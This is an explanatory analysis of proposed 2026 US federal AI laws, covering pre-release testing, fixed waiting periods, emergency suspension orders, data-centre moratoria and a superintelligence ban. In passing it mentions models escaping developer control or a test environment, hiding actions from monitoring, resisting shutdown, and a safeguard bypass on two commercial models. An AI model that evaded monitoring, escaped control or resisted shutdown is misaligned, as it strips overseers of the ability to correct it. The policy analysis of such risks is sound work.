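The department's testers would try to get around a model's safeguards at least as hard as real attackers would. They would estimate how likely the model was to cause incidents such as a loss of control, and give the developer a formal report on the risks and possible safety measures.

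#### Taking the test and passing it

The bill requires developers to submit their models for testing, but it sets no safety standard and gives the Secretary no power to reject a model. If testers found that a model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, this bill wouldn't stop the developer from releasing it. The public might not learn the result, because much of the testing would be classified and the bill doesn't require the department to publish its reports.

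This is probably deliberate. The bill's stated purpose is to give Congress evidence for later rules, and a licensing system needs an agreed standard, which does not yet exist. As a result, S. 2938 would do less than SB 1047 to keep a dangerous model off the market, despite the larger fines.

The bill could still delay a safe model because it doesn't define what counts as taking part. Suppose a developer submits a model on 1 March and wants to release it on 1 May, but the testers need until July. The developer could argue that it has cooperated fully and may go ahead, while the department could argue that releasing the model mid-test means the developer is no longer taking part. Facing penalties of $1 million a day or more, most companies would wait. The Secretary could also keep asking for more material, and the bill sets no deadline for finishing the tests. A sentence allowing cooperative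 developers to release after, say, 60 days would solve most of this problem.

The bill has a similar gap at the start, because the bar on deployment has no separate starting date. It seems to apply from enactment, up to 90 days before there is a programme to join. A court would be unlikely to read this as a three-month halt to all frontier releases, but the bill should have ruled out that reading.

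#### The permanent framework and nationalisation

The Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days of enactment and update it every year. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures, licensing requirements and ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically. If the department used all 90 days allowed for setting up the programme, it would have about nine months for testing before the first plan was due. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

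The department would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". The bill would only require the department to propose these options, and the government could not take over a company without some other legal authority, most likely a new law. But the bill would make a takeover easier in practice, because the code, data and weights that the Secretary could demand are most of what another team would need to run the model. Holding them would also make the department a very attractive target for spies.

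#### The request for a vote in September 2026

A year after introducing the bill, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote on it. They argued that the summer's AI agent incidents had removed any doubt about the damage agents could do, and wrote that "[i]ndustry-led evaluations are not enough" (quoted in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). On 29 September Hawley also argued in the Washington Post for mandatory testing before release.

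S. 2938 did not get a vote. BillTrack50 lists no action on it after its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, had signalled that his chamber would not act on AI before the midterm elections.

### Fixed periods of access before release

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed two bills that would give officials access to a model for a set number of days before its release. The first, S. 5061, dates from 21 July 2026 and is in the Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th) Legislative Design*. It would require developers to enter a frontier model in a federal registry and to give the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, access to the model and its weights at least 21 days before release.

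The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) would require developers only to give the NSA access to their models, though Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) describes this as mandatory government testing. The NSA would share security guidance that the developer could ignore. A developer that gave access on 11 May could release its model on 1 June even if the NSA had barely examined it.

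A company that failed to give access in time would have seven days after a warning to withdraw the model and hand it over. If it didn't, it would owe at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed on the market without the NSA's guidance. Delays at the NSA could therefore increase that company's fine, while a company that had followed the rule would owe nothing for them.

S. 5061 has no compute threshold. It covers any model that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security or public safety, or that someone could modify to perform that well. This would address Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 left out small but dangerous models. However, a developer might not know whether its model was covered until a new federal board decided which abilities count. Almost any capable open model could also arguably qualify, because someone could modify it.

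#### The AI Safety Board bill

Warner's second bill is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* names his co-sponsors as Democrats Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey. The bill had no number yet when Warner asked the Senate to pass it on 29 September 2026.

According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Developers would have to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release and have a safety plan. They would have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

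The board would also set enforceable technical standards and security controls, which neither S. 2938 nor S. 5061 provides for. Roll Call mentions no approval step, but a developer would take a legal risk by releasing a model that the board had found, during the 45 days, to fall short of a binding standard. For such models, the bill could come close to licensing, depending on how strict the standards were and what penalty applied to breaking them. Models that passed would face only a fixed wait.

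Warner asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected. He said the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to address the patchwork of state laws, and warned against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner".

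Cruz was right that this was a hasty way to pass a major law, since unanimous consent would have skipped the committee and amendments. His alternative was a bill on catastrophic risk that he was negotiating with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. But Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that morning that bipartisan talks had stalled and that senators might not introduce a bill before the election. Schatz argued that the Senate should act because companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" could not be relied on to regulate themselves. Warner promised two days later to keep pushing the bill.

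Nobody voted, so the episode is weak evidence of how much support a 45-day wait has. Review before release has attracted some Republican interest beyond Hawley. In the House, the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 18 September. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that the bill would require developers to let the NSA evaluate, before release, whether powerful models could be used in cyberattacks or to make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

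### Representative Jayapal's charter framework

On 1 October 2026, Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic representative from Seattle, proposed a return to licensing. Her National AI Charter Act is a published framework that she had not introduced as a bill as of late November. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), every AI company would need a public charter to operate and would have to have it reapproved every ten years. A new National AI Charter Authority would decide on charters for companies worth less than $1 billion, and Congress would decide on the rest.

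Under Jayapal's framework, a company with a charter would still have to demonstrate a high-risk system's safety in an isolated government facility and get federal approval before releasing it. Unlike S. 2938, the framework would not let a developer release a model that did badly in testing. Federal inspectors could also order a company to shut a system down.

Many of the charter's conditions have little to do with testing. A company could own AI systems or AI infrastructure, but not both, and it could not run a search engine or a social network. Google and Meta would have to break themselves up to qualify. Boards would need a union representative and a public-interest advocate, and executives would have to certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. These rules might delay an established developer much longer than any safety test would.

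Jayapal compares her charters to those of national banks, and the former competition regulator Lina Khan endorsed the framework on similar grounds. But an office in the Treasury now charters national banks. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791, and the bank closed 20 years later when renewal failed in the Senate by one vote. An AI company worth more than $1 billion would face a similar political risk every decade, however safe its models were. The framework would be easier to defend if the Authority used published criteria to decide on all companies.

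The Future of Life Institute's proposed *AI Threat Prevention Act*, dated 4 December 2026, would require independent safety testing before a company used or deployed a dangerous system, and would ban the most dangerous ones. Unlike most of the review bills, it would cover internal use.

### How long developers would wait

Two older American laws show that the effect of a review requirement depends heavily on what happens when the reviewer is late. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. They can then complete the deal unless officials ask for more information or go to court, so officials who are late lose the chance to act in advance. The maker of a new drug can't sell it until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, even if the agency misses its target date.

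| Proposal and status in December 2026 | Required before release | Fixed wait | If the reviewer is late | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 (introduced) | Taking part in Energy Department tests and handing over materials | None | Unclear; most companies would probably wait | No |
| S. 5061 (introduced) | NSA access and registration | 21 days | Developer can release | No |
| AI Safety Board bill (introduced; blocked on 29 September) | Access for the board and a safety plan | 45 days | Developer can apparently release | No approval step reported, but the board sets binding standards |
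| American AI Security Act (introduced) | NSA evaluation | None reported | Depends on whether the evaluation must be complete | None reported |
| National AI Charter Act (framework) | Company charter; federal approval of high-risk systems | None | Developer waits | Yes |

A company that finishes a model on 1 March and needs 30 days for its own tests could release it on 31 March. If it gives the NSA access on the first day, S. 5061 adds no delay, because the 21 days end on 22 March. Under the AI Safety Board bill, the 45-day wait makes 15 April the earliest release date, about two weeks later. This assumes that the company doesn't change the model in the meantime. Developers often adjust a model until shortly before release, and if each significant change restarted the waiting period, 45 days could easily become 90.

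A fixed wait also delays each release without making releases less frequent. A company that finishes a new model every three months would still release one every three months, each 45 days later. The wait would do little to slow development, since laboratory staff could still use the unreleased models. Licensing could also make releases less frequent if the authority rejected models or had too few examiners to keep up.

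Officials can sometimes restrict access to a model without any of these bills. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to require a licence before Anthropic gave any foreign national access to two of its models, including foreign employees in the United States. Mills reports that the department acted because of a method for getting around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide within hours. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, criticises the two sides for then spending 18 days negotiating a solution out of public view. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

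This was licensing without most of the protections a licensing law could offer, such as a published standard and a deadline for the decision. It affected American customers only because the company could not tell them apart from foreign ones. A developer with reliable identity checks could have kept selling in the United States, and the government would have needed some other power to stop it.

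## The FRONTIER Act and orders to stop a dangerous model

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a specific model, with a hearing and deadlines that Anthropic did not get in June 2026. An order could cover a model that is on sale to the public, used only by the developer's staff, or still in development. But the bill doesn't require approval before release, and much of it concerns disclosure and outside checks. The bill's co-author, Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, promised protection "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive" (Office of Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

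The bill, H.R. 9925, grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026 and later split into separate bills. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte hoped in September for a November committee hearing on H.R. 9925 and thought a December floor vote on a combined package was possible. As of early December, the bill had not advanced beyond introduction.

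### Three tiers of developer

The bill sorts developers above its compute threshold into three tiers by revenue and AI spending. Developers in every tier must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a framework, hire an auditor, register with the Commerce Department, and send officials regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Very large developers must also hire an independent verification organisation.

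Unlike SB 53, the bill would have a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, write minimum requirements for companies' frameworks. The House text doesn't expressly require a company's framework to meet them, although Rep. Lori Trahan's office assumes in its summary that it must. A court would probably agree, since the requirements would otherwise have no purpose.

The auditor checks only whether a company follows its framework, so a company that followed a weak framework would pass its audit but could fail verification. The verifier must report at least every six months, and within seven days if it decides an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. It can see unredacted records and question staff, and its work also covers models the company uses only internally.

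A bad report from the verifier would not by itself stop a model. The developer must publish a redacted copy and describe what it has done or intends to do about the verifier's recommendations, but the bill doesn't expressly require it to carry them out. The Under Secretary's rules might require this, since they must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action".

The developer chooses and pays its verifier, so a strict verifier risks losing a client. To try to offset this, the bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it has verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. This gives verifiers a strong reason to put their doubts in writing. Lawsuits are a weaker threat, because people harmed by a model could sue its verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death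 or serious injury.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would judge safeguards by whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This test is more precise than SB 1047's, which would have been whether the risk was unreasonable, but it could allow a lot of risk.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of helping someone kill 10,000 people. The expected loss is 100 lives, or $1.3 billion at $13 million a life, which is close to the figure US transport officials use when they weigh safety rules. A model with $20 billion in expected benefits would easily pass a test that compares expected benefits with expected losses. It would still pass if the chance of the disaster were 10%, which would raise the expected loss to $13 billion.

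Most people would not accept a 10% chance of 10,000 deaths in exchange for a better chatbot. A verifier could reject that trade by giving extra weight to very large disasters or requiring a wide margin for error. The bill gives some support for such caution by requiring safeguards "adequate to ensure" the balance. But it doesn't specify how to value lives or treat uncertain estimates, so two verifiers could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and the developer would have a reason to hire the more lenient one.

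The test also compares total benefits with total risk. If the benefits already outweighed the risk, a company could pass without adding a $10 million safeguard that would halve the risk. A better test would also require the company to have taken every precaution that was worth its cost.

Counting benefits makes sense because a rule based only on danger would keep a model that greatly speeds up medical research off the market, even though it may save more lives than it endangers. But the benefits go partly to the company and its customers, while everyone bears the risk.

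### The emergency order, step by step

An order requires a finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The harm must be one that could result from a single incident and from certain kinds of conduct, including help with a weapon, an autonomous cyberattack and a model's escape from its developer's control.

The word "imminent" may restrict the Secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the harm itself need not be close. If a model can already guide a novice through making a nerve agent, the risk exists today, even if nobody is likely to try for years. Read literally, the definition could let the Secretary use the power against any frontier model that poses a serious, foreseeable danger. A court might still require some urgency, because "imminent" would otherwise add almost nothing.

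#### The provisional order

The Secretary can begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the Secretary decides in writing that the danger is too imminent for that, the developer gets the chance to fix it promptly after the order.

An order could cut off certain users, forbid certain uses, or let the model run only with specified safeguards, instead of shutting the whole model down. The Secretary might, for example, stop a company's agents from using the internet but let its ordinary chatbot keep running. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe any corrective action that could remove the imminent risk. A developer can apply at any time to have the order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

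A developer that expects to win its hearing has reason to request one immediately, because an early decision can end a provisional order sooner. If the Secretary serves the order on 1 March, the developer has until 11 March to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. If the developer asks on 2 March, the decision is due by 1 April, and the order lapses seven days after the decision, by 8 April. If it waits until 11 March, the decision could come as late as 10 April, and the order would then lapse on 15 April, when its 45 days run out.

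At the hearing, the Secretary must hand over the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. But the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary appoints, also decides the outcome.

#### The final order and the courts

The Secretary must issue a final order, with its full written finding, before the 45-day provisional order expires, and cannot issue one after that. If the developer has asked for a hearing, the Secretary must rule on that case before issuing the order. A final order issued on 15 April would last until 14 July. The bill sets no limit on the number of renewals, so a suspension could last for years if the danger persisted.

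The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within ten days. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it. Before a final order, the courts can hear only constitutional claims, so a developer might wait 45 days to argue before a judge that the Secretary got the facts wrong. A developer with $20 billion in annual sales, all from the suspended model, would lose about $2.5 billion in that time. Under SB 1047, the state would have had to persuade a judge before it could stop a model, and Anthropic's draft federal bill takes the same approach, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

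A faster procedure makes sense if a model is about to cause a disaster, since a judge would need time to understand the evidence. Six weeks without independent review is harder to justify. The bill could keep the faster procedure and still let a judge review the order within, say, ten days.

Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, ten times the maximum for breaking the disclosure rules. Anyone who wilfully broke one could also go to prison for up to ten years. Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days, but the Secretary would only have to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order. The public might therefore never learn of a provisional order that expired.

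### What an order reaches

An emergency order can forbid a company from using a dangerous model to build its successor. By default, the order also applies to fine-tuned versions of the model and to later models trained largely on that model's outputs, so a developer couldn't get around it by distilling the model into a new one.

The power over development may not cover a model's first training run. The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations and that a company makes available or uses in commerce. A developer partway through the run could argue that it doesn't yet have a frontier model. The government would reply that the bill treats a company as a frontier developer once it starts training, and that Congress would not have mentioned development if it meant to exclude most of it. The government has the better argument, but a developer facing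 a long and expensive delay would have good reason to test it in court.

An order binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly helps the developer break it. Like a withdrawal under the EU's AI Act, it would not cover copies that third parties had already downloaded.

#### The only federal route

No other federal body, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block any attempt to do so outside the bill's process. The clause would therefore limit the government as well as empower it, since officials would have to follow the bill's rules on hearings and renewals.

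Export controls in June 2026 made two of Anthropic's models unavailable for less than three weeks, much less than the 45 days a provisional order could last under the FRONTIER Act. But with an order under the Act, the company would have had a right to a hearing and to be told the conditions for lifting it. The bill would have required the government to use an emergency order if it acted because it feared an imminent catastrophe, but the government could still have used export controls for a different national security reason, such as keeping a useful technology from foreign rivals. Officials could often give both reasons, and courts would have to decide which was the real one.

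### Would an official know in time?

The verifier is the most likely source of an early warning about a very large developer. Its 72-hour deadline for a referral to the Secretary starts only when it determines that a model's safeguards are inadequate and the risk is imminent. If a verifier saw worrying results on 1 March and spent two weeks confirming them, the referral would be due by 18 March. A verifier that failed to make a required referral would lose its licence.

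The referral rule also depends on the test of benefits and risks. A verifier that considered a model's benefits greater than its catastrophic risk would not have to refer it, however close the danger was. The Secretary could suspend the same model without considering its benefits, but might not learn of the danger without a referral.

Verification would also start late. The Under Secretary has 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules, and very large developers then have at least a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027 and the first verifier were licensed a year later, developers would not have to hire one until March 2029. The Secretary could issue emergency orders from the first day, but would receive no referrals from verifiers for about two years unless companies hired them early.

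The FRONTIER Act would require incidents to be reported within 72 hours, down from 15 days in the June draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The bill counts loss of control over a model or theft of its weights as an incident even if nobody is hurt, while California counts them only if they cause death or injury. An agent's escape from a test environment would therefore probably be reportable under the FRONTIER Act, though the bill doesn't define loss of control.

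The 72 hours begin only when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a report could meet the deadline and still arrive three days after the developer understood the problem. If an agent attacked another company's computers over a weekend, an order would probably come too late to stop that attack, though it could still prevent later ones.

Employees may learn of a danger before anyone outside the company does. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill lets members of the public send confidential reports of critical safety incidents, and an employee could presumably use that channel. But the channel doesn't cover a danger that has not yet become an incident, the Under Secretary isn't obliged to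 read reports from the public, and the bill doesn't protect employees from being fired for using it. California's protection for safety staff would probably remain in force, because the bill's preemption clause covers what developers disclose, not how they treat their employees.

The government needs someone who can assess all these warnings. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the only basis for the Under Secretary's post is one line in the bill's definitions. The bill authorises fees to cover the cost of registering developers, but it provides no money for technical staff to read incident reports or check a verifier's work. Without such staff, the Secretary would have to choose between trusting the verifier and trusting the company.

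The emergency power is therefore best suited to dangers that testing reveals some time before anyone can exploit them. If a verifier learned in March that a model could help design a virus, and the company planned to release it in May, the Secretary would have time to act. A model that its developer wrongly believed to be safe would be much harder to catch.

### Representative Trahan's rework

In November 2026, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would expand incident reporting, add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, and preempt only state laws less strict than the federal one. Democrats will hold the House majority from January, so Trahan will have less need of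 a Republican co-author there.

The July text already partly addresses recursive self-improvement. Large developers would have to assess risks from internal use and report on them regularly, and a company that let a model design its successor should mention that in its reports. But the company could focus on the danger of an accident and leave out how much of the research the model was doing. A specific rule could require it to report, for example, what share of its experiments AI systems had planned and run without human approval. An auditor could check that figure against the company's computer logs.

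Such rules could make an emergency order more likely, because the Secretary would have evidence about work that outsiders can't see. They would also give Congress the information it would need to set a limit later.

The July text bars states from placing new obligations on developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit, supports the bill but wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready, according to *What They're Saying* from the Office of Lori Trahan. The bill as introduced has no such delay, so California could lose the power to enforce its framework rules on the day of enactment, while developers would have at least another year to publish the frameworks required by federal law. Under Trahan's new version, Illinois could presumably keep an audit rule stricter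 than the federal one.

A state law that banned the release of dangerous models might survive even the July text, because such a ban falls outside the three areas. If so, New York could restore the ban its governor removed from the RAISE Act. But if the state also required an outside certificate of a model's safety, the preemption clause would block that requirement.

Lau and colleagues report that Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, also released an outline of a SAFE AI Act in November. The outline has no legal wording to compare with the FRONTIER Act, but it shows that some members of both parties still want to write frontier legislation together. Beyer also co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety, which plans to investigate the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress on how to respond.

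### The AI Kill Switch Act and the Senate draft

The AI Kill Switch Act, a 2026 House bill from Democrat Ted Lieu of California and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas, would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that developers, not the government, would operate the controls. They would have to keep the technical means to block accounts, cut a model's computing power, disable particular abilities or shut it down, and use them when the department ordered it. The FRONTIER Act does not require developers to keep these controls, so a company that received an emergency order might have no quick way to obey it without cutting off customers who depend on the model.

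In September 2026 Reuters reported on a Senate draft by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar that would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of some unsafe models, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court, according to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests.

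| | FRONTIER Act, July text | AI Kill Switch Act | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Introduced | Introduced | Under negotiation in September 2026; no published text |
| Who could order a stop | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | Not settled |
| Main trigger | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A loss-of-control incident, or unintended AI conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | A model that the government judges unsafe |
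| What it could stop | Development, internal use and deployment | Operation of a commercial model, in stages | Release |
| Time limit | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | None reported | None reported |

An order under the Kill Switch Act requires that something has already gone wrong, which may be easier to prove than a future catastrophe. A model that hid its actions from its developer's monitoring could trigger an order before it hurt anyone, and officials wouldn't have to show that the next incident could kill more than 50 people. But the bill is about loss of control, so unlike the FRONTIER Act, it would apparently not cover an obedient model that could help a terrorist make a weapon.

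According to Anadolu, the Kill Switch Act also covers only companies that offer a system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A model that a company kept for its own research would earn nothing directly, so the bill might not apply. This is a serious omission because a company might lose control of a new model while testing it, before releasing it to customers.

The FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act, both House bills, could conflict if Congress passed them unchanged. The FRONTIER Act would bar other agencies from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk unless the law they relied on expressly referred to the FRONTIER Act's emergency-order section. A developer might then argue that Homeland Security could respond to small incidents but not to the most dangerous ones. Congress could prevent this by citing that section in the Kill Switch Act.

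The Senate draft could delay more releases than either House bill if the government could block a model without showing that a disaster was imminent. A duty of care would not add a waiting period, but a cautious company might test for longer so it could later show a court that it had taken care. However, a power to block only releases would not stop a developer from using a model internally or training it further. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test their models, and officials could also use those tests to decide which models to block. The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on developer-paid verifiers to identify those models.

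## Bills to halt data centres, pause development and ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced two bills that would stop work without a finding that a particular model is dangerous, which an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would require. The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214) would halt construction of new computing capacity. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate, H.R. 10538 in the House) would pause work on every advanced model and permanently prohibit the most capable ones. As of early December 2026, both bills had gone to committee and neither had become law.

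### The data-centre moratorium

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced the moratorium in March 2026. They argued that it would allow time for strong federal rules on AI, according to Noor's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*.

The U.S. Senate text covers sites above 20 megawatts, but a site of any size also counts as an AI data centre if it is used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define. A university with a two-megawatt cluster for its own language models might therefore have to stop expanding it. The bill treats adjoining sites with the same owner as one, so a company couldn't avoid the 20-megawatt limit by splitting a large project into smaller adjoining buildings.

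The moratorium also covers upgrades, and the definition of a data centre includes server racks and other equipment, so replacing old chips with faster ones would probably count as an upgrade even if nobody altered the building. Replacing a broken chip with an identical one looks more like a repair, but a court or the Energy Department would have to decide.

#### How a hardware freeze would slow development

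Existing chips would keep working, so the moratorium would take effect gradually. Developers train larger models mainly by buying more and better chips, and they would lose that option in the United States. They could still use a larger share of their chips for training or make each training run longer. A developer that uses a fifth of its chips for three months to train its largest model could put ten times as much compute into the next one by using all of its chips for six months. At the recent growth rate, frontier training compute takes about 20 months to increase tenfold.

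In practice the developer would run short of chips much sooner, because it needs the same chips to serve customers and to try out ideas for the next model. But researchers would keep finding ways to do more with the chips they had. If the compute needed for a given level of performance kept halving every eight months, a fixed stock of chips could do the work of eight times as many after two years. The moratorium would probably slow development considerably after its first year, without stopping it.

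It would also favour whichever companies had the most chips when it began. Smaller rivals could rent computing power but couldn't build their own.

#### The laws that would have to pass first

To end the moratorium, Congress would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, which is the only condition about dangerous models. It would also have to prevent job losses from AI and share the companies' wealth with the public. New data centres would have to create union jobs and have the consent of nearby communities, and they could not receive subsidies or worsen climate change. If Congress set up a strict safety review but still allowed subsidies, the moratorium would continue.

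These conditions have little legal force, because a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of them. They are better understood as an agenda, with the construction freeze as a way to get the industry to negotiate.

#### Export controls and enforcement

The bill would stop American companies from building abroad instead. From enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to prohibit exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres or large-scale training in any country without comparable laws. Those laws would have to be comparable to the whole list of conditions, so probably no country would qualify. The EU's AI Act wouldn't be enough, since it doesn't require approval before release.

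American chipmakers would therefore lose most of their foreign and domestic markets for AI hardware at the same time. The export controls have no end date, so they would outlast the moratorium for any country that didn't change its laws. Foreign companies could still build with chips outside American control, which is one reason industry groups cite China in their objections.

The bill's domestic enforcement is surprisingly weak. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill sets no fine for violating the moratorium, so the government would presumably have to ask a court for an injunction. The Secretary would also have to publish quarterly reports on each data centre's energy, water, noise, wages and subsidies. These reports would be useful even without a moratorium, because a site's energy use roughly indicates how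 much computing it can do.

#### Local votes on data centres

Local voters have been more willing than Congress to restrict data centres. In *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, Landes cites a count of roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres in the November 2026 midterms, with about 33 restrictive measures passing. Voters were mainly concerned about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure.

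If a town refuses a data centre, the company may build it in another town, and the chips would still go into use, perhaps some months later. Local votes would slow AI nationally only if many places with spare electricity refused at around the same time. A federal moratorium would prevent companies from moving their projects elsewhere in the country.

Landes rightly warns against treating these votes as support for a ban on superintelligence. Companies could satisfy many of these voters without slowing AI. Under the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, companies made voluntary commitments on power supply, infrastructure costs and community investment. Keeping those commitments would give people worried about electricity bills less reason to oppose new sites, but it would not address fears of losing control of AI. The moratorium in S. 4214 is designed to keep both groups on the same side,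 since it would not end until Congress had dealt with both concerns.

### The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios's *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He introduced the bill in the Senate on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced it in the House the next day. The Standard lists Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona among the original sponsors. The Senate version is in the Commerce Committee and the House version in the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform.

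The bill combines a pause, a licensing system and a permanent ban. The pause would halt training and modification, and bar companies from deploying any covered model they had not yet released. The licensing system would follow, requiring developers to submit a plan to the new Department of Artificial Intelligence before starting work, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Tom's Guide adds that the department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it.

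A lot of research might continue during the pause. If deployment has its usual legal meaning of giving outsiders access, a company's staff could keep using unreleased models to write code and plan experiments. They couldn't train the next model, but they could prepare for it, and the company could keep buying chips unless Congress also passed S. 4214. The company might then quickly make up some of the lost time once the pause ended.

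#### Security fixes

A ban on modifying models would make it harder to fix models already on sale. Developers often repair a newly discovered weakness by training the model a little more. In June 2026, someone found a way around the safeguards on two of Anthropic's models. If that happened during the pause, a literal reading of the ban would prohibit the usual repair. The company could instead withdraw the model or put a filter in front of it, though the filter might also count as modifying the system.

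Published accounts of the bill mention no exception for security fixes. The sponsors presumably don't want to keep dangerous models unchanged, since they also want the department to supervise the removal of abilities such as resisting shutdown, which usually requires changing the model. But the department couldn't supervise anything until it existed, and a security weakness might appear in the first week.

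A short exception would solve most of this. It could allow changes that only make a model safer, if the company reported them and used no more than, say, 1% of the original training compute. Without such a limit, companies would have an obvious reason to describe ordinary improvements as security work.

#### When the pause would end

Critics can fairly call the pause open-ended because its end depends on the new department's staffing and rules. Large agencies nearly always have vacancies, so a literal reading of "fully staffed" might make the pause permanent. A court would probably accept less than full staffing, but developers would have to guess what level was enough.

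The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gives some idea of how long a new agency needs. Congress created it in July 2010 and it opened a year later, but it didn't finish its main mortgage rules until January 2013, and the Senate didn't confirm a director until that July. If the new department took as long to write its rules, the pause would last about two and a half years, in an industry that releases new models every few months.

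Supporters might reply that companies could wait out a pause with a fixed end date without making anything safer. That is a good argument against a short fixed pause, but it doesn't justify tying the pause's length to the speed of federal hiring. The bill could instead end the pause after two years unless Congress voted to extend it, which would put pressure on the department to finish its work.

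Another option is to let developers end the pause themselves by meeting a security standard. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, suggests that Congress could require companies to protect their models from theft by foreign governments before they train more powerful ones. This would give companies a strong reason to spend money on security, whereas under the Sanders–Casar bill even the most careful developer would have to wait for the government.

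#### Penalties

The penalties are much heavier than in most of the other bills. Tom's Guide reports that certain company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years for reckless violations. Others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry, according to The Standard. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

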